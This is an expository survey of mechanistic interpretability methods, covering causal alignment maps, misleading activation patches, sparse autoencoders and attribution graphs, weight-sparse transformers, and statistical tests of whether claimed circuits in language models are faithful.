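Philosophers debated this question about physical objects long before anyone applied it to language models. Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out that if any match between an object's states and a program's states counts as running the program, then almost anything runs almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also depend on one another causally in the way the program's parts do. According to Geiger and colleagues, the theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument because it holds even under this causal requirement.

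They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They defend this by arguing that causal explanations should let us answer what-if questions and control the network, and that a perfect map does both. Someone who wants the network to behave as if OR were 1 can look up the matching change to the activations, make it, and get the expected output. The map also makes it possible to change one variable without disturbing the others.

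They deny that every implementation gives a good explanation, and they illustrate this with a circuit. One part of it checks whether the first pair is equal. A second part computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No part checks the second pair separately, but that pair is equal exactly when the two parts have the same value. A suitable recoding can therefore turn the circuit into the algorithm that checks each pair. To imitate setting "the first pair is equal" to 0 in that algorithm, however, we have to fix the first part at 0 and also replace the second part's function, so that it returns 1 when the second pair is unequal.

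Geiger and colleagues think the algorithm explains this circuit badly because it is a poor guide to new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and then compare the answers. If the child has a step for "the second pair is the same", we can expect the child to succeed with a pair of arrows too, as long as they can tell up from down. We have no reason to expect this if the step exists only in our recoding. Geiger and colleagues therefore favour maps whose variables are native to the system, meaning variables the system itself uses when it handles new inputs.

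The John-and-Mary maps support this reply, since they gave excellent control over familiar names and little over new ones. But reversible networks learned accurate maps for every algorithm except *first object*, so we can't count on bad maps being hard to find. Geiger and colleagues therefore overgeneralise when they suggest that even these networks couldn't learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees. The reply also doesn't specify in advance which maps are native, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of systems and tasks.

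### Are variables encoded linearly?

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This restriction is somewhat plausible because a neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read a linearly encoded variable directly. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to find variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, grammar and games. They know of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. However, most of these studies looked only for linear encodings, which weakens this evidence.

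Some small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, are clear counterexamples. They learned to repeat sequences by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a length. If the same symbol appears twice, both copies lie along the same line, so no rotation can give each position its own coordinates.

Other apparent counterexamples are less clear. One study reported that a model trained on games of Othello had a non-linear representation of the board. Later work found a linear one by labelling each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Whether an encoding looks linear can therefore depend on the choice of variable.

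A curved arrangement doesn't settle the question either. Language models place the months of the year roughly on a circle. A circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate, so DAS can still find the variable. But the circular arrangement doesn't show that the model adds months by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B does this, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?".

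To find the month six months after August, the model could take six steps around a circle of twelve months, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. Both algorithms give the same answers. Using DAS with eight directions, Feucht and colleagues found both the starting month and the number of months to add in the input to the layer 18 MLP, with an IIA above 95%. Right after that MLP, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while the IIA for the result had reached about 100%.

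They then copied the result between different tasks:

- When they patched from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such patches worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly.
- When they patched from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Over 60% of such patches produced the expected number or that number plus 100, and none produced a month.
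- Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching from them into a sum produced different numbers.

The third result is hard to reconcile with steps around a circle, since 3 steps and 15 steps would end at the same point. The timing doesn't fit either, because at the last word of the question, a circle of answer months appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition.

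Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

Here the hypothesised algorithms did narrow the choice. The maps were linear, and the two algorithms predicted different results for some interventions. DAS had also trained a separate map for each task, so the maps weren't optimised for patching between tasks. The success of those patches is therefore much stronger evidence than IIA alone. The result covers one model and questions that count forwards, and it doesn't show how the model turns 14 into February.

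### Patches that use the wrong pathway

Restricting maps to rotations doesn't remove every problem. Makelov and others showed that patching a subspace can change a model's behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show this. Its input x is either −1 or 1, and its output is neuron 1 plus twice neuron 3:

| | Input −1 | Input 1 | Input −1, patched from input 1 |
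|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 (copies x) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 (copies x, but nothing reads it) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 (always 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, we patch the direction that points equally along neurons 2 and 3. The two runs differ in neuron 2, and the patch spreads half of this difference to neuron 3, which is normally dormant but does affect the output. The output changes exactly as if we had patched x, and this direction has an IIA of 1, yet the network computes its output from neuron 1. We can detect the problem by patching neurons 2 and 3 separately, since neither patch changes the output.

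According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and others replied that such "illusions" may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a patch, and that they depend on the definition of causality. In the example, patching the direction controls the output, so the direction is a cause if a cause is anything that changes the output when we intervene on it. But the patch is misleading about how the network normally computes its output, because the dormant neuron contributes nothing in normal use.

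In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) asked how often patches push activations outside their normal range. In theory, this is almost unavoidable. If the normal activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but copying one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Patches are certain to stay in the normal range only if that range is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In practice, they found abnormal activations with each of the three methods they examined, including a version of DAS.

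Such activations are harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network, but they can also produce false support for a hypothesis. In a small example by Grant and colleagues, adding the average difference between two classes to an input's activations switches the output to the other class. For one of the two inputs they patch, the switch comes entirely from a neuron that no normal input activates. The same patch can look successful in one context and switch the output to a third class in another, so testing it in a single context isn't enough.

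The error can go the other way and count against a correct hypothesis. Suppose a network has an OR neuron and an AND neuron, and computes XOR as

ReLU(OR − AND) + ReLU(AND − OR).

Without patching, the second term is 0 for every input, because AND is never 1 when OR is 0. But if we patch the OR neuron with base (1,1) and source (0,0), OR becomes 0 while AND stays 1. The second term then makes the output 1, whereas *either but not both* gives 0, so the OR node fails one of its 16 tests.

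To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues trained the map with an added penalty that pulls patched activations towards the average of normal activations with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to normal without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, they trained maps on some classes and tested them on the others. Maps trained only to minimise a version of this penalty did better than maps trained only to produce the expected outputs. The distance from normal activations explained 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller distances don't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active, and they have no general way to tell harmful abnormal activations from harmless ones.

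Requiring activations to stay close to normal ones wouldn't rule out the lookup tables in the theorem either. For each mixed combination, the proof requires activations that give the right output and that no input already uses. These can lie right next to the activations of an ordinary input with the same output.

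## Can the variables of the graph be learned from the network?

Researchers can fit an alignment map only if they already have an algorithm in mind. Without an algorithm, they have to get the variables of the graph from the network itself, and bad variables can spoil an explanation even if every arrow is correct.

Suppose a network reads reviews and determines whether each one is positive and whether it is about food. Let s be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and let t be 1 for food and 0 for films. The network mixes s and t in two neurons, as the equality example mixed L and R. One neuron holds s + t and the other holds s − t. Half their sum is s, and half their difference is t.

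If the neurons are the nodes, the graph has four arrows, one from each neuron to each answer. Interventions confirm all four, since changing either neuron alone changes both s and t. But the graph makes the two questions look entangled, whereas a graph with s and t as nodes needs only two arrows. Changing a single neuron is also a poor way to control the network. Both neurons are 0 for a negative film review, and if we raise the first to 1 in order to change only s, s and t both become 0.5. Since all four arrows are correct, testing them further wouldn't reveal these problems.

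This network has as many neurons as variables. A layer can also represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) explains that this works best if the features are rarely active together. For example, one neuron could hold a − b, where a is active on French text and b on computer code. A positive value means French, a negative value means code, and the reading is wrong only when both are present. How someone describes such a unit can depend on which texts they look at. Three collections of texts led to three confident but incompatible descriptions of one coordinate of the sentence representations in BERT, an early language model.

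### Why observation isn't enough

Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover hidden variables, and the graph that connects them, from measurements that mix them together. For example, one might try to recover the positions of objects from the pixels of an image.

Let A and B be independent random digits, and let C be the last digit of A + B. Whatever A is, every value of C is equally likely, so A and C are also independent random digits. They carry the same information as A and B, since anyone who knows A and C can work out B. Suppose we see only pictures that an unknown procedure makes from two hidden digits. A procedure that starts from A and B can produce the same pictures, equally often, as one that starts from A and C. We therefore can't determine which pair the procedure started from, however many pictures we see.

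If the measurements are weighted sums of independent, non-Gaussian variables, statistical methods can recover those variables. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this isn't possible in general for non-linear mixtures. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that for any set of two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many other sets have the same distribution and fit the same data, even though each new variable depends on all the old ones.

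Locatello et al. also trained more than 12,000 models on images, using six methods meant to separate the hidden factors. The random seed and the settings seemed to affect the results more than the choice of method did, and without labels for the true factors, they found no way to tell which models had separated them well.

### What experiments add

Suppose someone makes a new set of pictures with B fixed at 4 while A varies. We can then rule out describing the pictures by A and C, because both of those variables change, whereas describing them by A and B leaves one constant. Fixing A instead wouldn't have helped, because A appears in both descriptions. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) makes the general point that recovering hidden variables up to order and scale requires intervening on each of them at least once.

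"Up to order and scale" means that we can't determine the variables' order or units. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) points out that we can't do better in its setting, because we don't observe the hidden variables directly. The paper also recovers the graph between the hidden variables.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) shows how such a proof can work when the measurements are polynomials of the hidden variables. Suppose there is one hidden variable z, the measurements are quadratic in z, and a quadratic formula must reproduce them from a learned variable v. Under the paper's conditions, v and v² must then both be at most quadratic in z. If v contained z², v² would contain z⁴, exceeding that limit, so v must be linear in z. With several hidden variables, the same argument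 makes each learned variable a weighted sum of the true ones, plus a constant.

An experiment that fixes one hidden variable while the others vary freely removes the remaining mixture. We require one learned variable to stay constant throughout the experiment. Any weight on the other hidden variables would make it change, so those weights must be zero. If the measurements aren't polynomial functions of the hidden variables, the method needs experiments that fix each variable at many different values, and it recovers the variables only approximately.

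Real interventions are often messier. They may shift several variables at once without cutting them off from their causes, and which variables they affected may be unknown. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that even these interventions can reveal the full graph. However, a learned variable may still be mixed with any of its parents that are also parents of all its children. The theorem assumes additive Gaussian noise (or a similar noise model), the faithfulness condition and enough variety between settings. For ten variables with 15 direct dependencies, it requires at least 36 settings.

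### Learning from pairs of texts

We can set any activation in a language model, but to set "sentiment" we need to know which combination of activations represents it. We can change the text, though. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) used pairs of images that share some unknown factors, and *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to text.

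A sparse shift autoencoder takes the difference between a model's activations on two texts and describes it with as few numbers as possible. A linear function must be able to reconstruct the difference from those numbers. In the network with the reviews, changing only the sentiment moves both neurons by the same amount, and changing only the topic moves them by opposite amounts. Describing either change takes two numbers if we use the neurons and one if we use s and t, so using as few numbers as possible means using s and t.

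The proof assumes that the model encodes concepts linearly. It also requires that, for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged collectively change all the others. No concept has to change alone. With sentiment, topic and language, for example, it is enough to have some pairs that change sentiment and topic, some that change sentiment and language, and some that change topic and language.

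If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. If they always change by equal amounts, every difference lies along one line, and the method learns a single feature that combines the two. If the amounts vary independently but neither is ever zero, describing each pair takes two numbers with almost any two axes, so the preference for few numbers no longer favours the right axes. More pairs of the same kind don't help. The position paper by Joshi and colleagues makes the general point that what we can identify depends on the variation we have access to.

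The table compares the method with ordinary sparse autoencoders and with probes trained on concept labels. All three use activations from Gemma-2-2B. The score measures how well the learned features correlate with the labels, and a perfect score is 1.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary autoencoder | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
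| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The large gain is on simple word pairs that Joshi and colleagues built to test correlated concepts. On the real datasets the gains are small, and the labelled probes show that the activations contained more information than the method recovered. The theory assumes that the researcher knows how many concepts vary. When Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more features than the number of varying concepts, the scores fell substantially, although steering the model with the features worked better.

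### Sparse linear features

An ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't need pairs. It rewrites a layer's activations as

activations ≈ b + z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + …

where each d is a learned direction, b is a constant, and the z values say how active each feature is. There may be tens of thousands of directions, but almost all the z values are zero on any one input. Training minimises the reconstruction error while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active features low.

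A transcoder uses the same kind of features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the computation. Both methods limit the hypothesis space to explanations whose variables are sparse and have one direction each. Further assumptions depend on the type of autoencoder. According to *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), the assumption behind ReLU autoencoders is that a flat boundary can separate the inputs that contain a concept from the rest, while the assumption behind TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k most active features, is that concepts differ by angle.

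A sparsity penalty can favour the wrong variables. Suppose a layer's activations are the direction "animal" for most animals and "animal" plus "dog" for dogs. With one feature for each direction, a dog activates two features. We could instead have one feature for animals other than dogs and another, with the combined direction, for dogs. The reconstruction is still perfect, and every animal now activates only one feature. The penalty therefore favours an "animal" feature that doesn't activate on dogs, a problem known as absorption.

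Shi and colleagues report that in Gemma-2-2B, a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". Removing a feature specific to that word lowered the score of the correct first letter by more than 6 points relative to other letters, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. A graph of the model's computation on "short" would therefore have no node for "begins with S", even though the model used that information.

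Optimizing the objective can also produce features that are not in the data. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data made of two random clusters, each with one true feature. A random set of 1,000 features had a better combination of reconstruction error and sparsity than the best set of two.

### Do the same features come back?

If an autoencoder finds the network's own variables, training it again should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which adds it back to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in the other autoencoder by both directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Identical directions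 have a similarity of 1 and directions at right angles 0.)

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one reappeared in the others. They compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. The table also includes a comparison of smaller autoencoders from the survey by Shi and colleagues.

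| Model | Features per autoencoder | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | Similar decoder direction in one other run | 94% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | Similar decoder direction in at least 95% of the other runs | 52% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder | 30% |

The rows differ in more than size, but Paulo and Belrose also varied the size within one model and found that larger autoencoders had a smaller share of their features in common. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had descriptions that predicted their activity well, so even a feature with a good description may not appear in another autoencoder.

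About 10% of the GPT-2 features in the 2026 study almost never reappeared in other runs. Removing a random group of them damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable features. But they weren't just noise, because they filled much the same region of the activation space from run to run.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run found a different one. In such cases the whole plane would be a better node for a causal graph than any single feature in it.

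Longer training makes features more stable only up to a point. In the same GPT-2 setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words). Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features strictly matched those of the full autoencoder after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already close. They also prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features if, among other conditions, the best set of features is unique and training finds it.

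The type of autoencoder also has a large effect on stability. In GPT-2, 81% of features were stable with a ReLU and a simple sparsity penalty, compared with 52% with TopK, but the ReLU autoencoder's reconstruction explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). A stable feature can still be incorrect. If the penalty favours an "animal" feature that does not activate on dogs, every run may learn it.

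### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph uses transcoder features to explain a model's output on a single prompt. Anthropic introduced the method in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*. For a prompt such as "What is the color of grass?", the steps are as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. Put it in place of the model's MLPs to get a *replacement model*.
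2. Run the original model on the prompt, record how much each attention head attends to each word, and fix these patterns in the replacement model.
3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, add the difference back as an *error node*. On this prompt, the replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original.
4. Draw an arrow between two active features if one contributes to the other. With attention fixed, the size of the contribution is the first feature's activation times the weights that connect them.
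5. Prune the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output.

The error nodes make up for any inaccuracy in the transcoder, so the exact match in step 3 is no evidence for the features. The share of influence that passes through the error nodes is more informative. Suppose a "grass" feature contributes 4 points to a "green" feature and an error node contributes 1. Then the features account for 80% of what activates "green". If they also account for 80% of the next step, only 64% of the influence along the whole path avoids error nodes.

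For an 18-layer model, 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output avoided error nodes, so the graphs left 39% unexplained. With transcoders confined to single layers, the explained share was only 37%. Most of the improvement seems to come from shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. The explained share per step rose only from 78% to 80%. Compounded over these path lengths, the per-step shares give about 40% (0.78^3.7) and 60% (0.80^2.3), close to the measured totals. These figures are for graphs before pruning, which removes still more.

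The 39% doesn't include a further omission, which is that the graph treats the attention patterns as fixed. For the sentence about John and Mary, a graph could show that a head copies "Mary" to the end, but not why the head attends to Mary rather than John, which is the main thing one would want to know.

In case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers estimated from their own impressions that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Shi and colleagues found no independent audit of how faithful such graphs are.

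### Can the features predict an intervention?

A causal graph should show which node to change to get a different output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports a small test of this. On the question about grass, the model activates two features that look almost the same. Both respond to code about the colour green and promote words related to green. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect.

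The two features differ in their effect because they feed into different features. The one that matters connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connects to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

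They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means the feature that did so always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
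| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

In a group of four, a score of 0.457 means that the right feature ranks about 2.4 on average, compared with 2.5 for guessing. With all the information, the average rank is about 2.1. The groups were hard on purpose, and Anthropic describes the results as preliminary. But researchers normally name the nodes of an attribution graph using texts that activate each feature, and here using those texts to identify the feature that mattered was hardly better than chance.

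### Training networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network whose own neurons make good variables. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

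On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another records whether the mark is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end, where that value determines the closing mark. Here the neurons can be the nodes of the graph, and the researcher doesn't need an autoencoder or error nodes.

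Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same capability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but they had not managed to keep circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by the standards of 2026.

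It is also unclear how much we can learn about an ordinary model from a sparse one. Two networks can do the same task differently, as GPT-2 and Pythia seem to do in the John and Mary task. Circuit condensation starts from an existing model, but its extra training may change how the model produces a behaviour, so the small circuit may not be the one the original model used.

The OpenAI researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In a few early examples, changing an interpretable part of the sparse model and sending the change across a bridge altered the ordinary model's output in the expected way. However, a bridge is a kind of alignment map, and training can fit it to the cases in the training data. The evidence would be stronger if a sparse circuit correctly predicted how the ordinary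 model responds to interventions that were not used to train the bridge.

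## How can a restriction be tested instead of assumed?

Sparse networks, linear maps and a cap on the number of parents restrict which explanations a researcher considers. A restriction can make the search feasible, it can leave a single answer, and it can be true of the network, meaning that the right explanation is among the candidates.

A quick search with a unique answer can still give the wrong one. Suppose a network computes XOR, and a researcher considers only explanations with one gate, either OR or AND. The search takes two checks. It selects OR, which matches the network on three of the four inputs, while AND matches on only one. OR is still the wrong explanation, but it would have a perfect score if the test data left out (1,1).

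Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation right. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a network contains a true explanation of its own behaviour, and a good explanation matches its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that there is no single correct explanation, and that "the best explanation" has an objective meaning only after a researcher has chosen which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations to allow and how to measure error. Even then, the best allowed explanation may be bad, as OR is here.

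A researcher can test a restriction by checking whether the best candidate it allows makes wrong predictions. They can also relax the restriction, for instance by allowing three parents instead of two, and see whether a clearly better explanation turns up. Both tests depend on the candidates' scores, which are harder to trust when there are many candidates.

### How many tests does a choice among many candidates need?

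If 1,000 people each guess ten coin flips, someone will probably get all ten right. Similarly, when a researcher tries many explanations and reports the best one, it may fit only by chance.

Suppose each test is a randomly chosen intervention, and an explanation scores 1 if it predicts the result and 0 if it doesn't. Its true accuracy is its average score over all the interventions the researcher might have drawn. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, covers m independent tests of one explanation. The probability that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). With K candidates, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most K times as large. Setting K·e^(−2mε²) equal to 0.05 gives

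ε = √(ln(20K) / (2m)).

With 95% confidence, no candidate's measured accuracy, including the winner's, exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε. The table shows how many tests are needed to reduce ε to 0.05.

| Candidates | Number | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation, fixed beforehand | 1 | 600 |
| Ten-node DAGs with known order and at most two parents | 1.1 × 10^10 | 5,200 |
| All ten-node DAGs | 4.2 × 10^18 | 9,200 |
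| Subgraphs of GPT-2 small with 1% of the edges | a 789-digit number | 364,000 |
| All subgraphs of GPT-2 small | 2^32,491 | 4.5 million |

(Asiaee uses a version that also limits how far the measured accuracy can fall below the true one, which raises the 600 to about 740.)

Each doubling of the number of candidates adds only 139 tests, so considering all ten-node DAGs takes about 15 times as many tests as considering one. The superexponential number of graphs is therefore a much smaller problem for gathering evidence than for a search that tries every graph. The bound also overstates the number of tests needed, because many circuits behave almost identically and tend to pass the same tests by chance.

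Restricting GPT-2's circuits to 1% of the edges cuts the number of tests by a factor of 12. This reduction and the guarantee about the measured accuracy of small circuits both hold even if the right circuit is large.

A less demanding solution is to search with one set of tests and then test the best explanation on a new set. Because this explanation is fixed before the new tests, 600 of them are enough, however many candidates the search considered. But the new tests can only show how accurate the explanation is, so all 85 circuits that compute XOR in the small network would pass.

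*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general. It suggests that statisticians develop corrections for screening thousands of neurons at once. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that researchers must count a claim that misses its mark as failed and can't quietly replace it with a weaker one.

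### Stopping early without fooling oneself

The figure of 600 holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the score after every 100 tests and stops when it looks good is more likely to get a good score by chance.

Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, lets researchers check their results as often as they like. One version works like a series of bets. For each possible value of the true average score, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The researcher can therefore rule out every value whose gambler has reached 20 dollars, no matter when the testing stops. When the scores vary little, the gambler wins quickly, so the researcher needs few tests.

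Asiaee applied this to sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. For each set, Asiaee restored the heads' clean activations in corrupted prompts and measured the recovery.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests to certify at least 0.90 | Tests to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

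A version based on Hoeffding's inequality needed 1,875 tests to certify 0.90 for the 13 heads, so the betting version saves a lot of computation. But the betting version certified all the sets, including two more with 9 and 11 heads, so it can't be used to determine which one is the mechanism. Asiaee says that the method solves the problem of estimating a score reliably but leaves open whether the explanation captures the causal structure.

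A certificate also depends on which interventions the researcher samples. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Asiaee kept the 256 of 512 neurons in one layer whose activations varied most, then swapped some of their activations with those from another image. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time. At 50%, agreement fell to 69%, and none of the reduced networks in the comparison reached 90%. A fidelity of 0.99 therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how severe the interventions were.

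### Comparison with untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs' emotional content, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a check against similar mistakes. Researchers apply the same method to networks with the same architecture but random weights, which serve as null models, and calculate

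p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

A small p means that the trained network's score would be surprising if training had contributed nothing. The study used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, and a trained network has to beat all 20 to pass at the usual 5% level. Correcting for separate tests of 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks.

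The study tried this on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. When the probes had to tell whether a film review was positive, those on every layer of BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks.

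A random network can do well here because it still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews. The choice of null model therefore matters. Shuffling the labels, a common alternative, only tests whether the activations carry any information about the labels, and a random network could pass that test too.

Comparison with untrained models also showed that the flexible alignment maps reached perfect IIA even when the model had not been trained. But the study calls its test "a very low bar". If a method finds more in a trained network than in random ones, training has produced something the method can detect, but several rival explanations of it may pass the same test.

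### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six circuits through three strict tests:

- *Equivalence*: on random examples, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.
- *Independence*: after the researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
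- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should change its score more than removing an edge from a random path added to it usually does.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| John and Mary | Fail | Fail | Fail |
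| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled programs are a useful control because their correct circuits are known and pass the tests. The two circuits that fail every test come from GPT-2 small, while the other two discovered circuits come from smaller transformers. In the equivalence and independence tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it only means that the test found no significant discrepancy. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a discrepancy.

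The minimality failures were substantial. The researchers could remove about 20% of the edges from the John-and-Mary circuit, and about half from the circuit for later years, with little effect on fidelity.

Two more lenient tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. In the first, both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model significantly better than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. This is limited evidence for the circuits, because even a random circuit that large can fail if it lacks one crucial edge. In the second, removing either circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size.

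But the measure of damage was unreliable. In both GPT-2 tasks, when Shi and colleagues removed components by patching in activations from other prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit. This didn't happen when they used zeros instead. They conclude that damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

### Networks with a known circuit

If researchers know the right circuit, they can check directly whether a restricted search finds it. Compiled transformers make this possible, but their weights don't resemble those of trained networks. *InterpBench* (2024) instead provides 86 transformers, each trained to respond to interventions as a known circuit would, which gives them more natural weights.

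*InterpBench* treats recovering an accurate circuit in these networks as a minimum requirement, because a method that can't do so won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on such a model. Bayat Makou and colleagues point to concerns that results on synthetic networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

The way researchers build such collections may also favour easy cases. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add networks for 30 more programs, but added only 8, because 21 of the trained networks didn't reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs and one program took too long to compile. Excluding the failures was necessary, since their circuits weren't known, but programs that a transformer learns easily may also have circuits that are easy to find.

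### When the right explanation isn't among the candidates

A researcher can accept several explanations, rather than look for a single one, if they all predict the same result for every intervention of interest. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. The method keeps all the candidates that fit the evidence so far and looks for the least resource-intensive intervention for which two of them predict different results. It then runs that intervention on the network and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It stops when no allowed intervention can separate the remaining candidates.

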